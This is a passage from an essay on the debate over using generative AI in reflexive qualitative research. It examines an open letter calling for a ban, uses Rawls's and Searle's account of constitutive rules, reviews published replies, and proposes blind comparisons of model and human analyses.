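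The list of assumptions has to refer to particular passages because a general statement is too easy to write. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), AI agents were instructed to describe their assumptions about autism before they saw any data, and to consider which perspectives they might favour. This instruction is sensible, and people could use it too, but an agent could write a thoughtful page about the medical model of autism and then code the data exactly as it would have otherwise.

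The organisers could also give half of the analysts a project note saying that the lead researcher expects to find trauma. They could then check whether these analysts use trauma codes more often, and whether they mention the note when asked what affected their coding. With a model, they could estimate the note's effect fairly precisely by running the same model many times with and without it. This is harder with people, because someone who has already read a transcript can't read it afresh. The organisers would have to compare groups of researchers, and would need many more than eight.

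A signatory might object that participants have no special authority over what their remarks mean, and that Braun and Clarke do not think themes are correct or incorrect. So the sealed notes should only direct the judges to certain passages. The judges would ask whether an analysis did anything sensible with those passages, even if it did not reach the participant's own explanation.

Another objection is that blind judging hides the researcher's background, which reflexive researchers consider part of the analysis. The judges will have the transcripts, so knowing who the analyst is matters less. The organisers could also reveal who wrote each analysis in a second round and record how many verdicts change. If many do, the two sides would know how much of their disagreement is about the author rather than the analysis.

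The signatories and the critics would also need to agree on what counts as a difference. For example, the signatories might agree to withdraw their prediction of a worse analysis if the model's average falls within the range of the eight researchers on all four measures. The critics might agree to stop calling the model's work good enough if it falls below that range on two of them. Either result would apply only to that model and that kind of interview, and someone would have to repeat the test as models change.

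Before testing any model, the organisers should try the measures on people. Experienced reflexive researchers ought to do better than students who have learned only to fill in a positionality template. If they do not, the measures probably do not capture what reflexive researchers value, and the two sides should choose different ones.

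## When a definition sets the rules of a research practice

If a language model did as well as experienced researchers in a blind test, a signatory of the open letter could accept the result and still deny that the model had done a reflexive analysis. On the strongest reading of their letter, Jowsey and colleagues are stating a rule of a practice. Under that rule, a positioned human researcher must do the reflexive analysis, so anyone who hands it to a model has stopped following the method, however good the output. Someone who moves a rook diagonally has likewise stopped playing chess, even if the move wins a piece.

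### Rules that define a practice

In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), the philosopher John Rawls argued that some rules only summarise experience. A researcher who finds that interviews go badly after lunch might make it a rule to hold them in the morning, and she can ignore the rule when an afternoon looks promising. Other rules define a practice, and the actions they govern would not exist without them. People can throw a ball and run without any rules, but nobody can steal a base unless the game of baseball exists. Rawls imagined a batter who asks for a fourth strike because he thinks it would be best on this occasion, which the other players would take as a joke. The batter can argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but then he is proposing to change the game for everyone.

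John Searle, who later devised the Chinese room, called rules that define a practice "constitutive" and gave their general form as "X counts as Y in context C". Table manners, by contrast, regulate eating, which existed before them.

Promising depends on constitutive rules. Under these rules, when a researcher says "I promise to send you the transcript by Friday", her words count as taking on an obligation. An email program set to send the transcript on Friday may well be more reliable than she is, but it has not made a promise.

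Sport has clearer cases. In October 2019 Eliud Kipchoge ran the marathon distance of 42.195 kilometres in Vienna in 1:59:40. The run did not count as a world record because fresh teams of pacemakers took turns shielding him from the wind and cyclists handed him drinks. He had still run the distance in under two hours, and the rules were no reason to doubt that a human being could do it.

Testimony under oath is a third example. A witness swears to tell the truth, answers questions from both sides and risks prosecution for lying. A security camera does none of this, so its footage is not testimony, but the footage may show who robbed the shop more accurately than a witness can. Courts therefore admit it as another kind of evidence, usually with a person to explain where it came from.

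The comparison with testimony fits research better than the comparison with sport. The point of a marathon is the running itself, not getting the runner to a place 42 kilometres away. But a court wants to find out what happened in the shop, and readers of a study of patients want to learn about the patients. If a rule kept useful evidence from them, that would count against the rule.

### What the rule can settle

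In Searle's form, the signatories' rule might be that an interpretation counts as a theme in reflexive thematic analysis only if a positioned human researcher developed it. If a student took all her themes from a model, an examiner could then tell her that she had described her method wrongly. The rule would also establish who is responsible for the findings, since a person would have developed every theme.

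No definition can settle whether a model could produce an equally illuminating analysis. If a model had produced Acquaviva's "GP lottery", with the same quotations and explanation, it would not be a theme under the rule, but a doctor who read it would learn just as much about why patients with good GPs are anxious.

Researchers who follow the rule seldom rely on it alone. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of how software engineering students experience their reliance on AI, used no generative AI to code its data or construct its themes. It cites Braun and Clarke's view that AI cannot make meaning, along with findings that AI handles latent meaning badly, draws no clear boundaries between themes and lacks analytical depth. Better models could overcome those weaknesses, and the researchers would then have to decide whether the rule alone was enough.

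### Porridge for dinner

Braun and Clarke's own idea of methodological congruence is looser than a rule of chess. In *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, they compare a study to a dinner. In Britain, pasta and salad are congruent with dinner, and porridge is not. But a host may serve porridge if she explains why, and her guests can judge her explanation. They mention the chef Heston Blumenthal's snail porridge as a dish that might work.

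Braun and Clarke also write that they do not review studies to see whether "the rules" have been followed, and that quality does not depend on sticking to "the recipe". They want researchers to know what they are doing and why, and not to accept directives uncritically, including their own. A researcher who lets a model suggest initial codes, recognises that this fits poorly with her method and defends the choice seems to meet this standard. Some readers will reject her defence, but the standard requires them to consider it first.

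The signatories could reply that a researcher is as essential to the practice as a host is to a dinner party, so an analysis done entirely by a model falls outside that practice. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a model to do the whole analysis. It is less effective against a researcher who uses a model for part of it, because that researcher is still taking part in the analysis.

### Who may set the rule

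Braun and Clarke have as much right as anyone to say what belongs to the method they created, and they have revised it before. In *Everything changes… well some things do*, they recall that in 2006 they thought they were writing a paper to give to their students, and called the method just "thematic analysis". They later added "reflexive", partly to distinguish it from other methods and partly to stress the researcher's role. They also renamed the phase "searching for themes" as "generating initial themes", because "searching" suggested that themes were waiting in the data.

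It is normal to make a new rule for a new technology. In 2020, after shoes with thick foam soles and carbon plates had spread through distance running, World Athletics limited the soles of road-racing shoes to 40 millimetres. But World Athletics governs its sport, whereas reflexive research has no governing body. The letter covers "approaches such as" reflexive thematic analysis, many of which other people developed. Its 419 signatures are evidence of wide support among experienced researchers, but other reflexive researchers disagree and had no say in it. Braun and Clarke themselves describe thematic analysis as evolving "in our own writing, and the writing of others".

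Journals and examiners have more practical power, since they can reject a paper or fail a thesis. *Qualitative Inquiry*, which published the letter, later published at least four replies between February and June 2026, so its editors evidently do not consider the question settled.

An umpire can answer Rawls's batter, who wants a fourth strike, by citing the rule, but a committee deciding whether to keep that rule needs other reasons. The signatories still need to give their colleagues such reasons, because those colleagues are asking whether to adopt the proposed rule at all.

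### Reasons that do not depend on what models can do

One reason for the rule is that somebody has to answer to patients and correct the article if a published theme misrepresents them. This justifies requiring a named researcher to defend every theme with evidence from the transcripts, without citing the model as an authority. She could do this for a theme that a model first suggested, much as a barrister answers for an argument that a junior colleague drafted.

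Responsibility is also a problem for the view that humans and machines share reflexivity. *Technological reflexivity in practice* (Wheeler, 2026) describes using ChatGPT and two established analysis programs, MAXQDA and NVivo, on a climate change survey in which more than 1,300 people aged 8 to 25 imagined a fictional peer's life in 2050. Wheeler argues that reflexivity is distributed unevenly across researchers, tools and institutions, and accepts that this raises questions about accountability. She is surely right that software influences what an analyst notices. But if ChatGPT bears part of the responsibility for misreading a nine-year-old's answer, the child has nobody to complain to about that part. It seems better to say that Wheeler is fully responsible for the analysis, even though the software influences it.

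The relationship with participants is another reason. Someone who describes a painful childhood to an interviewer may have agreed to talk because a person would listen. Karhu and colleagues distinguish a model that codes alongside the researcher from one that stands between her and the participants, for instance by conducting the interviews or answering her questions about transcripts. *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) objects to putting a model in between, arguing that this distorts the conditions in which sound knowledge can emerge. The objection has some force when a researcher only queries her transcripts through a chatbot, but much less when she reads every transcript herself and then asks a model what she has missed, because a person has still read what the participants said. Researchers can also ask participants what they would mind. Some might prefer a program on the researcher's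 own computer to another stranger reading about their childhood.

The researcher's own learning is the best reason for keeping models out of the early phases. Karhu and colleagues think people learn less about their subject by reading a model's output than by working with the data. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, for example, the first author started with seven candidate themes, on matters such as how working with AI made students feel and whether they controlled it. The team later arrived at two contrasting themes about reliance. Someone who got those two themes from a model in a minute might not know why the seven were unsatisfactory. This would explain why the signatories exclude models even from initial coding.

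It is also a claim about people, and researchers could test it. Half of a group could code interviews by hand while the other half corrected a model's codes. A month later, both halves could try to recall remarks that contradict their themes. If the hand coders did much better, supervisors would have a good reason to make students code by hand, whatever models can do. They could conclude little from that result about a model that criticises codes after the researcher has finished them.

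Karhu and colleagues also mention the pleasure of finding codes and building themes. That pleasure is a good reason for a person to decline to use AI, but it doesn't justify stopping a colleague who finds coding tedious. Their worry about publishing better supports a general rule. Researchers are under pressure to publish more, and they may drift towards small-q research if AI makes it much faster. If a few doctoral students start finishing their analyses in a week, the others may feel they have to follow, as honest cyclists did when their rivals took drugs. A common rule could protect people who want to work slowly. A complete ban would be simpler to state than a rule about acceptable uses, but reviewers usually cannot tell from a finished paper whether a model suggested a code.

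### From "cannot be reflexive" to "may not use"

In a passage that De Paoli quotes, the signatories say that only a human can do reflexive analytical work, and that the use of generative AI is "therefore" inappropriate in all phases. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be:

1. Reflexive analysis requires a reflexive researcher.
2. A language model cannot be reflexive.
3. So a language model cannot be the researcher in a reflexive analysis.
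4. So a reflexive researcher may not use a language model.

The third statement follows from the first two, but the signatories need a further premise to get from the third to the fourth. Similarly, a marathon requires a human runner and a watch cannot run, but it does not follow that runners cannot wear watches.

The signatories could say that everything a researcher uses must itself be reflexive, but this would rule out tape recorders. They could say that only a reflexive being may suggest interpretations. But suppose a researcher prints out passages, shuffles them and reads them in pairs, hoping an odd pairing will suggest a connection she had not considered. The shuffling is not reflexive, and few of her colleagues would object to it. The signatories might answer that shuffled paper suggests nothing until she interprets it, whereas a model supplies an interpretation in finished sentences.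 That difference is real, but it matters mainly because people may accept a finished interpretation without examining it.

The premise would then be that using a model leads researchers to examine their own assumptions less. This is plausible and would justify at least some restrictions, but it is a claim about how researchers behave, and the evidence is thin and mixed. Users of the DeTAILS program often questioned the AI's output instead of their own assumptions. Goh reports an example of the opposite from the study of 371 classroom transcripts. The AI had counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, and the human analysts had dismissed it. The disagreement made them reconsider what they counted as reasoning, and by Goh's account they had been wrong. Goh sells AI research tools and chose the example, but it still shows that a model can sometimes prompt reflexivity in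 researchers, whether or not the model itself is reflexive.

Ahluwalia and colleagues accept that models are incapable of genuine reflexive analysis but recommend using them as devil's advocates. They think a model's "otherness" produces friction that can make researchers notice their own assumptions. Their position is consistent, so a person can believe everything the signatories believe about models and still reject the ban.

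### Four replies

Most of the published replies dispute the ban without arguing that models are reflexive. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2026, opposed categorical rejection. Several sources have made more detailed proposals about what to allow.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, published hers in March. She wants to deal with the ethical and environmental risks through governance. On method, she asks who has epistemic authority, roughly the standing to decide what the analysis concludes. The analysis is AI-led if a model proposes the themes and a researcher approves them, but the researcher is still leading if she has drafted a theme and asks a model to find remarks that do not fit it.

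This distinction sets a more sensible limit than banning models from every phase, but it is hard to apply to intermediate cases. A researcher who accepts 98 of a model's 100 suggestions has formal authority but may exercise very little of it. One could check by adding a few codes that the transcripts plainly contradict and seeing whether she removes them.

Friese and colleagues replied in the same month. They think that complete rejection would isolate qualitative research and stop its methods from developing, and they propose using AI critically and "under close researcher leadership and control", as people already use other analysis software. That comparison is weaker than it looks, since NVivo's basic tools do not interpret anything. A better argument of theirs, which Glessmer quotes from a later paper by Nguyen-Trung and Friese, is that reflexivity has never required isolation. Researchers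 already "think with" books, diagrams and colleagues. The signatories could say that books and colleagues have human standpoints behind them, but diagrams do not always, and nobody bans diagrams. (Friese represents a start-up that develops AI for qualitative analysis, as Karhu and colleagues note.)

Nguyen-Trung and Friese also appeal to congruence in arguing against enthusiasts who cite a model's agreement with human coders as proof that it can do reflexive analysis. They regard coding as a way around limits of human memory that a model does not share, so they would replace line-by-line coding with a long conversation in which the model retrieves passages and contrasts and the researcher works out what they mean. This may be a good method, but Karhu and colleagues expect researchers to learn most from the part of the work it gives up. Glessmer likes the idea of using a model to find half-remembered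 quotations but worries that people under time pressure will accept whatever sounds plausible.

In June, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer set out the most practical proposal, in *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*. They ask for "technological reflexivity", an idea that Wheeler traces to Trena Paulus and Jessica Lester. It means examining how a tool, and one's own choices in using it, affect the analysis. A researcher would:

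- assume that the model is biased, and find out what it tends to amplify or leave out;
- analyse part of the data herself and compare her reading with the one she reaches using the model;
- keep a record of her prompts and how she revised them, as she would for an interview guide;
- ask the model for rival readings and for cases that contradict her themes, and decide for herself what to make of them.

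Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer can leave open whether a model understands anything, because all the reflexivity here belongs to the researcher. In their comparison of readings, a Big Q researcher can use a difference only as a prompt to go back to the transcripts. She could also carry out every item on the list and still rely on the model for most of her analysis, though a record of prompts would at least give her readers a chance to notice.

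Steve Powell, one of Friese's co-authors, uses the model for a much narrower task. In his form of causal mapping, a model reads a short passage and extracts each claim that one thing influenced another, together with the exact quotation. Suppose a patient says that once the clinic opened on Saturdays she no longer had to miss work, so she could attend. The model would record one link from Saturday opening to not missing work, and another from not missing work to attendance. On the 48 interviews about loneliness in London, this method produced about 3,392 links in roughly twenty minutes. People choose the question and the vocabulary, and they interpret the map. Anyone who doubts a link can read its quotation.

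Powell places this closer to small q and does not present it as reflexive thematic analysis, so he can accept the signatories' rule and still use a model. But he has to leave out much of what reflexive researchers look for. For example, the speaker who made the remark about the mother, at one end of the scale, did not say that one thing caused another, and the researchers inferred the connection behind their label. A model that followed Powell's instructions would probably skip the remark.

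None of the letter's five authors appears to have published an answer to these replies by early December 2026. According to De Paoli, Lupton had responded to earlier online comments on the letter with the rhetorical question "AI Worship: the new Religion". That may describe some enthusiasts fairly, but it does not apply to Greenhalgh, who shares most of the signatories' worries. To answer her, they would have to explain what a researcher does wrong if she codes every transcript herself, writes her themes, and only then asks a model which remarks she has explained away.
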